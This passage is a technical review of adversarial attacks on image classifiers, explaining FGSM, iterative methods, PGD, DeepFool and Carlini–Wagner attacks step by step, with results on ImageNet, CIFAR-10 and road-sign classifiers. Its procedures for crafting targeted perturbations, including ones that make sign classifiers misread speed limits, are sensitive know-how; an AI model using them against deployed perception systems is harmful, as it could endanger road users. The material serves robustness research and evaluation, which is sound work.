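x(n+1) = Clip[x(n) + α · sign(∇L(x(n), y))]

1. Start from the original image.
2. Run a backward pass on the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid range.
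5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Each step clips every pixel to within ε of its value in the original image. With ε = 8/255, a pixel that started at 250 on the 0-to-255 scale must stay between 242 and 255, however many steps the attacker takes. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label y with the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

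Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 on the 8-bit pixel scale. They took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer, with ε measured on the same scale. An ε of 8 therefore requires 10 backward passes, and an ε of 16 requires 20. They chose the rule by judgement, to let the image reach the edge of the allowed range without making the experiments too slow.

Small steps help because a gradient describes the network only near the image where it was calculated. As the pixel values change, hidden units switch on and off and the class probabilities shift, which changes the gradient. FGSM uses the first gradient to take a single step as large as the limit allows, so it can overshoot.

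For example, suppose the logit gap is 0.08, the limit is 0.1, and only one pixel matters. Raising that pixel by d lowers the gap by 2d until d reaches 0.05. Another hidden unit then switches on, and any further increase in d raises the gap by 4 times that increase. A single step of 0.1 therefore takes the gap to 0.08 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.18, which leaves the network further from a mistake. Two steps of 0.025 take the gap to −0.02, which changes the label, and an attacker who checks the label after each step can stop there.

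Kurakin and colleagues saw signs of overshooting on ImageNet. They attacked Inception v3, a standard classifier that labelled 78% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. The table shows its accuracy after each attack, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale. The two attacks that target the least likely class count as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label, not just the target.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
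|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so an ideal attack would never become weaker as the limit grows. The one-step attack did become weaker, so it must have missed better perturbations within the limit. Repeated steps towards the same target nearly eliminated correct answers.

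Repetition helped the untargeted attack much less. FGSM left 31% to 37% of the labels correct at limits between 2 and 32, and the basic iterative method still left 25.9% correct at ε = 16, so the choice of loss can evidently matter as much as the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues found the correct label among the network's top five for only 28.8% of images at that limit, which means that when the attack worked, it usually pushed the correct label out of the top five. The attack had probably made little progress on the images still classified correctly, and a slightly larger limit would not have helped much.

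At very small limits, a single step can be almost as effective as many. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares FGSM with a 20-step attack on a small MNIST network that labelled 98.6% of unaltered digits correctly. At ε = 0.02, accuracy under the 20-step attack was still 97.6%, nearly the same as under FGSM. The gap widened at larger limits, and at ε = 0.15 the 20-step attack brought accuracy down to 32%. We would expect this if the loss is nearly linear close to the image and curves farther from it.

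### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general name for repeated gradient steps that stay inside a limit. The "descent" in the name comes from treating the attack as lowering the negative of the loss. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, each run begins at a random point within the limit:

x(n+1) = Π[x(n) + α · sign(∇L(x(n), y))]

Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the limit with the nearest image inside it. The full procedure is:

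1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Run a backward pass on the current image.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient.
4. Project the image back inside the limit, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point if the budget allows, and keep the most damaging image from all the runs.

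For an L∞ limit, projection is the same as the clipping in the basic iterative method. If the original value was 0.60, the limit is 0.03 and a step takes the value to 0.635, projection returns it to 0.63. For an L2 limit, projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. The usual L2 step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. Papernot and colleagues list the same settings for the basic iterative method and PGD in their library, plus an option for PGD that switches the random start on or off. Many papers use the two names interchangeably.

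The step size α has to suit the number of steps. If the image starts at a random point, a pixel value may begin at one end of its allowed range when the best value is at the other end, 2ε away. The number of steps times α should therefore be at least 2ε, but steps that are too large bring back the overshooting problem. Some later attacks adjust the step size as they run.

Restarts protect against a run that gets stuck on a low peak in the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the final values were close together, with no outliers. Yet the final images were about as far apart as two random points within the limit. Along a straight line between two of these peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but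 stayed well above its value at a random point.

Because the runs ended at similar loss values, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD. If there were higher peaks that gradient steps could easily reach, some runs would probably have found them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could still exist, and ten images are a small sample. The conclusion also applies only to runs long enough for the loss to level off, and many published tests stop after ten steps without showing that it has.

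The same experiments confirm that the gradient at the original image becomes less reliable as the image changes. As the limit grew, the perturbations that PGD found aligned less and less with that gradient, and some even pointed partly against it. FGSM can't find such perturbations because it follows only that gradient.

Attacks with more steps and more starting points take more computing time. FGSM needs one backward pass per image, and the basic iterative method needs one per step. PGD needs one per step in every run, so twenty steps from ten starting points take 200 backward passes per image. An attacker can easily do this for one photograph, but the computing time adds up for anyone testing a network on thousands of images or computing new perturbations throughout training. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* still describes FGSM as the usual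 first test of robustness, with multi-step attacks needed for a full evaluation.

### Results on road-sign classifiers

Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a network with three convolutional layers on all 47 classes of the LISA dataset, at 128×128 pixels. It labelled 84.9% of the unaltered test images correctly. FGSM at ε = 0.10 reduced accuracy to 17.3%. PGD, with ten steps of 0.02, reduced it further, to 12.4% at half that limit (ε = 0.05) and 5.2% at ε = 0.10.

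The size of these changes in pixel terms is unclear because Tadessa and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and don't say whether ε applies before or after that step. A limit of 0.10 is therefore either about 26/255 or about 13/255. They also tested FGSM up to ε = 0.60, where accuracy was 7.3%, but a change that large is far from subtle in either case.

Their PGD results also show how the step size and number of steps can limit an attack. Accuracy was 4.21% at both ε = 0.20 and ε = 0.30. The attack took ten steps of 0.02, which can move a value by at most 0.20 in total. If it started from the original image (the paper mentions no random start), raising the limit to 0.30 made no difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would still classify about 4% of images correctly under an attack that could use the full 0.30.

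The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks can be far wider on GTSRB. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three standard image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and attacked half of the 12,630 test images. FGSM at ε = 0.03 lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about one percentage point. PGD at the same limit, with a random start and ten steps of 0.006, lowered it by between 41 and 47 points, so testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated their robustness.

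In *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025) found FGSM much more damaging to their own GTSRB network, which takes 50×50 images. The network's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 25.5% as ε rose to 0.1, and PGD lowered it further.

| Source | Network | Dataset | ε | Accuracy before | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
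| Tadessa and colleagues | Three convolutional layers | LISA, 47 classes | 0.10 | 84.9% | 17.3% | 5.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | AlexNet | GTSRB | 0.03 | 94.3% | 93.0% | 46.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | VGG16 | GTSRB | 0.03 | 97.3% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | EfficientNetB0 | GTSRB | 0.03 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 55.5% |
| Martinović and colleagues | Own convolutional network | GTSRB | 0.1 | 98.8% | 25.5% | Lower, no exact value |

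We can't rank the networks by robustness from these rows, because the limits, image sizes and attack settings all differ. The tiny effect of FGSM in Gao and colleagues' test is especially hard to interpret, because the loss may bend sharply close to the images or the FGSM code may have been weaker than intended. Papernot and colleagues warn that high accuracy under attack can mean either a robust network or a weak implementation of the attack, and we can't tell from the accuracies alone which applies here.

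Gao and colleagues' PGD results probably understate the damage too. They ran the same attack on a second road-sign dataset, ArTS, where EfficientNetB0 scored 92.14% at ε = 0.03 and 92.21% at ε = 0.05. The difference is tiny, but a thorough attack should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged when the limit grows. The ten-step attack evidently missed some damaging perturbations within the larger limit.

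Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. Gao and colleagues rated every possible confusion between two signs, giving the highest rating to those that could cause a serious accident, such as reading Speed Limit 30 as Speed Limit 80. Across about 6,300 images, PGD at ε = 0.03 raised the number of these mistakes from 33 to 539 for AlexNet and from 16 to 118 for EfficientNetB0. These mistakes made up about 16% of AlexNet's errors under attack and 4% of EfficientNetB0's. The attack was untargeted, so it didn't favour dangerous labels over harmless ones. An attacker who wanted the classifier to read a particular speed limit would use a targeted attack, and these counts don't show how often that would work.

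All of these are research networks, several of them small, that classify cropped signs. The attackers changed the pixel values directly, which on a car would require altering the image data after the camera had recorded it. Results for one network design may also not hold for another. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared the usual targets of road-sign attacks, including LISA-CNN (about 740,000 parameters) and GTSRB-CNN (about 16.6 million), with five general-purpose image classifiers. They trained every design on both datasets and attacked a Stop sign and a Speed Limit 30 sign, changing only selected areas of each sign and penalising large changes instead of setting a fixed limit.

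LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool. Trained on LISA, it labelled the visibly altered Stop sign as Speed Limit 45 with a probability of 99%. ResNet18, one of the general-purpose designs, gave the same wrong label to the version of the sign altered to attack it, with a probability of 89%. That probability dropped to 31% when the researchers made the changes inconspicuous. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both kinds of attack. The comparison covers only two signs, but it suggests that researchers' habit of testing attacks on LISA-CNN has made road-sign classifiers look easier to fool than they generally are.

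## How is the smallest sufficient perturbation found?

The attacks in the previous section fix the size of the change and then raise the loss as far as they can. Szegedy and colleagues posed the reverse problem, which fixes the wrong label t and minimises the size of the change:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over every δ with C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

An untargeted attack replaces the first condition with C(x + δ) ≠ y.

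The length of the smallest δ is the distance from the photograph to the nearest edge of the region labelled t. In the untargeted version, it is the distance to the nearest decision boundary, whichever class lies on the other side.

These distances give more information than a test at one perturbation size. Robust accuracy is the share of images that keep their correct label under every change of size up to ε. If five correctly labelled images lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 from a boundary, robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.3 and 20% at ε = 0.6. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, because the ranking of two networks can change as ε grows.

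Labels switch abruptly, so the condition on the label has no useful gradient, and an attack needs a smoother substitute for it.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the target label becomes more probable. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is large, the cheapest option is to leave the image almost untouched, and the label doesn't change. If c is close to zero, size costs almost nothing and the search ends well past the boundary. The smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the target label. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.)

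The attacker finds that value with a line search, which means picking a c, solving the whole problem, checking the label, then adjusting c and repeating. Szegedy and colleagues solved each problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable within set bounds. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients. The result is an approximation because a deep network's loss isn't convex. If the loss were convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, the procedure would give the exact answer.

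The attack is slow because every new c needs another full optimisation, with many backward passes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that, on a laptop, the attack took more than 4 seconds for one MNIST digit and more than 50 seconds for one photograph on the slower of two CIFAR-10 networks. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take nearly six days.

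### DeepFool

DeepFool does without the constant and calculates directly how far to move. For a linear classifier with two classes, there is an exact formula. Write the logit gap as g(x) = w·x + b, so that the label changes where g(x) = 0. With only two pixels, the points where this happens form a straight line, and the shortest way to a line is at a right angle to it. The weights w point in exactly that direction, so

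δ = −[g(x) / ‖w‖₂²] · w, which has length |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂

Suppose the gap is 4x1 + 3x2 − 4.5 and the image is (0.8, 0.6). The gap is then 0.5 and w = (4, 3) has length 5, so the boundary is 0.1 away. The formula gives δ = (−0.08, −0.06), and the new image (0.72, 0.54) lies on the boundary. FGSM would lower both pixels by 0.071 to reach it, a perturbation that is smaller in the L∞ norm but slightly larger in L2. With more pixels, the boundary becomes a plane or hyperplane, but the formula stays the same.

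The boundaries of a deep network curve, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. Compute the logit gap and its gradient at the current image.
2. Pretend that the gap is linear with that gradient, and move to the nearest point where the linear version reaches zero.
3. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new image.

This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose only one pixel matters, and raising it by d changes the gap to (1 − d)² − 0.64, which reaches zero at d = 0.2. The gap starts at 0.36 and falls at a rate of 2, so the first step is 0.36/2 = 0.18. At that point the gap is 0.0324 and the rate is 1.64, so the second step brings d to 0.1998. Further steps approach 0.2 but never cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues often saw the same in real networks, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this brings d to 0.2038, just across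 the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates a distance for every wrong class by dividing its logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient. It then steps towards the class with the smallest estimate. Suppose Stop leads Yield by 2 and Speed Limit 45 by 4, and the gradients of those gaps have lengths of 10 and 40. The estimates are 0.2 and 0.1, so the step goes towards Speed Limit 45, even though Yield has the second-highest logit. DeepFool repeats this choice at every step, which requires a gradient for every class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

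DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. Each step takes the shortest path from the current image toward the decision boundary, which may not lie on the shortest path from the original photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the resulting perturbation is minimal, although they believe it is close.

"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" measures a perturbation's relative size by dividing its L2 length by that of the image. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the average was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM, about 25 times as much. On a uniformly mid-grey image, 0.0019 would be equivalent to changing each colour value by about a quarter of one 8-bit step.

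This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, though. FGSM has no rule for choosing ε, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the same ε, the smallest that made the network mislabel 90% of them. Images close to a boundary received equally large perturbations as images far from one, whereas DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. FGSM also changes every pixel value by the same amount, which suits the L∞ norm but makes the perturbation larger than necessary in L2. When the researchers compared the attacks in L∞ on four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

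DeepFool's advantage over the L-BFGS attack was mainly speed. On the same four networks, it took about a thirtieth of the time or less, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller.

### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty form but replaced the cross-entropy loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x') = max[(highest logit among the other classes) − z(t), −κ]

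The constant c now multiplies the second term, so a larger c puts more weight on changing the label. If κ is 0, f measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, and it falls to zero once the target's score matches it. After that, the search can lower the total only by shrinking the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after testing seven candidates on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. Three candidates that used softmax probabilities reached the target on only 44% to 55% of the images. Cross-entropy always reached the target, but with an average distortion of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit gap. Both distortions are well above the 1.76 Carlini and Wagner report for the finished attack on MNIST, so the two tests probably use different scales, and only the ranking is safe to rely on.

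Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the constant c must balance perturbation size against loss along the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one. The target's logit rises fairly steadily along this path, so a c that works at the start still works at the end. But the target's softmax probability stays near zero for most of the path and then rises sharply. They measured its average gradient at about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial one. Any c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the search moves toward the wrong label almost regardless of distance.

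They apply the same reasoning to cross-entropy, but it doesn't hold for the loss on a target label. By the formula in the previous section, that loss has its strongest gradient while the target is still improbable. The problem is that the loss keeps falling after the label has changed, because the target's probability can still rise, for example from 60% to 99%. How far the search goes past the boundary therefore depends on c.

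Suppose that the current label's logit exceeds the target's by 2, that this gap falls by 10 per unit of L2 distance, and that no other class matters. The boundary is then 0.2 away. With the logit loss, every c above 0.04 gives a perturbation of exactly 0.2. With cross-entropy, only c = 0.08 gives 0.2, and c = 1 gives about 0.44.

In a real network, the logit loss also depends somewhat on c. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works. In their tests this took 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. In 70% of cases, the result was within 5% of what the best possible c would have given, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

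**Keeping pixels valid.** For the search itself they used Adam, an optimiser common in training, which carries momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping the pixels after each step can interfere with that momentum. Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping by writing each pixel value as

x(i) + δ(i) = ½ [tanh(w(i)) + 1]

Adam then adjusts w(i), which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. This change of variables mattered less than the choice of loss. With the logit loss, plain clipping after each step gave a slightly lower average distortion on random targets, 3.41 compared with 3.47 for the change of variables.

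The confidence parameter κ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit. At κ = 0, the search can stop at a tie, which even a tiny disturbance may undo. At κ = 5, it continues until the margin is 5, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as the next most probable class. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances and suggest higher values for images that should also fool a second network, including one protected by defensive distillation.

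Rounding the pixel values to whole 8-bit steps can return an image that lies right on the boundary to its correct label. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner repaired the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored the problem, but it matters for perturbations as small as theirs. On ImageNet, the average L2 distance to the easiest wrong label was 0.32. Every changed value must move by at least 1/255, so a rounded perturbation of that length can alter at most about 6,700 of an image's 268,203 values, or 2.5%.

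### How close the boundaries turned out to be

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. It produced the chosen label every time. This success rate of 100% means less than it seems to, because they counted a success however large the change was. The distances are more informative:

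| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, easiest wrong label | DeepFool, any wrong label | Carlini–Wagner, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

These are average L2 lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 network already mislabelled about 20% of its images, which lowers the figure for the easiest wrong label. A change of 0.33 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, which is the same size as a 32×32 road-sign crop, shifts each pixel value by about 1.5 steps on the 0–255 scale.

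Carlini and Wagner also built an L∞ attack, which improved much less on earlier methods. With random targets on CIFAR-10, it needed an average change of 0.013, against 0.014 for the basic iterative method. For the easiest wrong label, the basic iterative method needed a smaller change (0.0078 against 0.0092). On ImageNet, FGSM reached the chosen label for only 2% of random targets.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" also claims that an ImageNet photograph can be given any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes the pixel's value by one step. This may be true of some photographs, but the paper's own averages don't support it as a general claim. The average change needed was 0.006 (about 1.5 steps) for a random target label and 0.01 (about 2.5 steps) for the least likely label.

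All this made their L2 attack typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

Gradient descent can't directly minimise the L0 norm, which is the number of changed pixels, because that number changes only in whole steps. Carlini and Wagner instead eliminate pixels one at a time. They run the L2 attack, estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to the result, and reset the least useful pixel to its original value. They then freeze that pixel and run the attack again on the rest. They repeat this until the attack fails, then use the last set of pixels for which it succeeded.

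An earlier method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), starts with an empty set of changed pixels and adds to it. At each step it looks for the pair of pixels that would most raise the target's logit while lowering the others, and changes both. With random targets on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's elimination method changed 13 pixels on average, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 58. JSMA couldn't run on ImageNet because each step would have to compare about 2^36 pairs. The elimination method needed 410 pixels on ImageNet, less than 0.5% of the image. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set.

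### What a measured distance proves

Every distance that these attacks find is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary. If an altered image at a distance of 0.33 gets the wrong label, a boundary lies no more than 0.33 away, but the search may have missed a nearer one. DeepFool's average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.85, but Carlini and Wagner reached even randomly chosen labels in less than half that distance. Showing that no boundary lies within a given distance requires a mathematical proof about the network, which is much harder to obtain than an upper bound.

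A loose bound can lead to wrong conclusions about a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images attacked with FGSM, and measured its robustness during retraining with both FGSM and DeepFool. The improvement looked larger with FGSM, and the FGSM measurements didn't show an early drop in robustness that appeared with DeepFool.

A longer search can lower the bound but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues therefore save computing time by rejecting a new network if a short attack already puts its robust accuracy below an established network's at every ε. However, the established network's curve is also an upper bound, so a better attack could still show that the established network is the weaker of the two.

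### Faster attacks since then

Several newer attacks avoid the search over c by adjusting a limit on the perturbation's size as they run. Scionis and colleagues adapted one, APGDmin, from a fixed-limit attack. It keeps the perturbation within a radius that changes at each step. Whenever a step produces a wrong label, the radius shrinks towards the smallest successful perturbation so far, and otherwise it grows. A single run therefore moves back and forth around the boundary, and the attacker keeps the smallest successful perturbation. The idea comes from an earlier attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN).

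*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of such attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any attack had found for each image, with 100% as a perfect match. In the L2 norm, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which separates the length of each step from the size of the gradient, ranked first on both datasets and scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10. In the L0 norm, σ-zero led with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

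The best implementation of DeepFool listed there scored 40.6% on CIFAR-10 in L2, but took only about a thirteenth of DDN's running time. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it leaves most of the allowed passes unused. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack ranked outside both the top five and the bottom five. Cinà and colleagues had to cut its steps drastically to fit the limit, so its rank reflects its efficiency and is weak evidence of what it would find with unlimited time.

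A fixed-limit attack can also measure distances if the attacker repeats it with different values of ε. Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved ε until they had one limit that worked and one that didn't, then narrowed the range between them. Used this way, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, matched DDN's 92.9% in L2. In the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in another library, whose default of five restarts used up the allowed passes too soon.

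*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) presents a family of attacks that extend DeepFool, and reports that they find smaller L2 perturbations with less computation than existing methods. The benchmarks by Cinà and colleagues and by Scionis and colleagues did not include these attacks, so they provide no independent evidence for this result.

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the best result for each image. Their pool includes DDN, FMN, σ-zero and APGDmin, but not DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack. They compared the combination, with up to 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers commonly use to test robustness at one ε. The test covered 13 networks trained to resist attacks, none of which they had used to choose the combination.

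At AutoAttack's usual L2 limits, the combination gave robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack's or lower on all 13 networks, with an average difference of 1.5 percentage points. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the combination and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In L∞, AutoAttack's figures were lower by 0.2 points on average. Researchers have concentrated on that norm for years, so there may be little room left to improve gradient attacks. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so they can badly overestimate the distance to the boundary in a network whose gradients are useless.

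## Why can a pedestrian be relabelled as something unrelated?

The usual training procedure makes no distinction between mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist and mistaking one for a mailbox. The second error is much stranger and could be more dangerous, because a driving system that treats mailboxes as stationary may not allow for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

For a photograph of a pedestrian, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p(pedestrian). If a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "cyclist" or to "mailbox". The classes are numbered in an arbitrary order, and the labels carry no information about which classes resemble each other. Networks tend to treat pedestrians and cyclists as similar, but only because the photographs are similar. Nothing in the loss keeps the region of images labelled "mailbox" far from photographs of pedestrians.

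### The nearest boundary can belong to an unlikely class

By DeepFool's estimate of distance (the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients), even a very unlikely class can be the nearest. Here is an invented example:

| Class | Logit | Gap to "pedestrian" | Length of gradient difference | Estimated L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6 | – | – | – |
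| Cyclist | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mailbox | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The network gives "mailbox" a probability of only 0.6%, compared with 12% for "cyclist". But as the image changes, the gap between the "pedestrian" and "mailbox" scores closes five times as fast as the gap between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", so the mailbox boundary is half as far away.

DeepFool would make the network label this pedestrian "mailbox". An attack that raises the cross-entropy loss may not, because the gradient of that loss weights each wrong class by its probability. At the original image, the pull towards "cyclist" is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 and the pull towards "mailbox" is 0.006 × 5 = 0.03. If the two directions are at right angles and the logits change linearly, a single step along the gradient produces the label "cyclist" after a distance of about 2.1. Under the same assumptions, many tiny steps also start mainly towards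 "cyclist", but the probability of "mailbox" grows faster, and the label becomes "mailbox" after a distance of about 1.9. The same network and photograph can therefore give different wrong labels under different attacks.

The new label also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. For an L∞ limit, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient difference instead of by its length. Suppose the gradient difference for "cyclist" is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, and the one for "mailbox" is concentrated in four values. The sums are then about 55 and 10, so the L∞ distances are 0.036 for "cyclist" and 0.5 for "mailbox". The easier label to reach is therefore "cyclist" if the attacker may change every value slightly, but "mailbox" if the attacker may change a few values a lot.

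### Untargeted attacks usually end at a related label

Real networks behave less erratically than this example might suggest. When the attacker accepts any wrong label, the network often assigns a class that resembles the right one. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, saw one kind of sled dog mistaken for another.

Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, measured which wrong labels an attack produces on CIFAR-10. After 20 steps of untargeted PGD, their network labelled more than 40% of the dog photographs as cats, and more than 40% of the cats as dogs. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other nine classes, no class could have received more than about 11%.

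Hou and colleagues explain this by the probability weighting described above. Given an image of a dog, a network usually assigns "cat" more probability than "lorry", so the gradient points mainly towards "cat". They conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the most similar classes. When they trained a network with extra weight on the pairs of classes that were hardest to separate, the share of dogs relabelled as cats fell to 30.6%. This supports their explanation, although the method also made the network more robust in general, which could account for some of the drop.

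Ordinary mistakes follow much the same pattern. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) sorts the CIFAR-10 classes into broader groups, so a ship mistaken for an aeroplane stays in the vehicle group. For one network trained to resist attacks, PGD at 8/255 caused more mistakes, but about 77% of the wrong labels stayed in the right group whether the images were attacked or unaltered. If the groups are the four vehicle classes and the six animal classes, evenly spread errors would stay in the right group about 47% of the time.

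The largest check used ImageNet, whose 1,000 labels are arranged in a hierarchy by meaning. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They attacked each network with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's method, collected 289,244 altered images that at least one of the other networks also misclassified, and examined the labels those other networks assigned.

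In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the five most probable labels for the unaltered photograph. One of those five is the correct label, so 71% of the errors fell on just four of the 999 wrong labels. Many of the errors also stayed within the same branch of the hierarchy:

| Original photograph | Labels in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Expected if wrong labels were spread evenly | Wrong label from the original top five |
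|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 79.3% |
| Building | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% | 76.5% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

The last three rows show that a runner-up label need not be related in meaning to the original. For motor vehicles, 79.3% of the wrong labels came from the original top five but only 47.2% were motor vehicles, so at least 32% were runners-up from some other group. For buildings, the figure is at least 57%. A network may score a label highly because of the background or another object in the picture. A picture of a pedestrian beside a mailbox could well have "mailbox" as a runner-up, and an untargeted attack might then need only a small perturbation to make it the top label.

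These figures support only limited conclusions. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed PGD to change each value by up to 38/255, which is a large and probably visible change. They also recorded labels from networks other than the one under attack, and these may differ from the labels in a white-box attack. ImageNet has no class for pedestrians, so the results don't directly estimate how often a pedestrian would be relabelled as a cyclist, a mailbox or anything else.

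### Targeted attacks can reach almost any label

Attackers can choose an unrelated label as their target. The optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues used takes a target label as an input, so the ostrich labels on their example photographs reflect the researchers' choice and do not show that the network preferred ostriches. The network was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The researchers picked the photographs at random and discarded no failures, so they did not select only those that were already close to an ostrich boundary.

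Kurakin and colleagues automated the choice of target label with their least-likely-class method, which picks the label with the lowest predicted probability. For a well-trained network, that label usually has little to do with the photograph. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and distinct.

Carlini and Wagner's average L2 distances show how much the choice of target matters:

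| Dataset | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label | Hardest label, if the change were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 24 steps of 255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 2.3 steps |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 1.1 steps |

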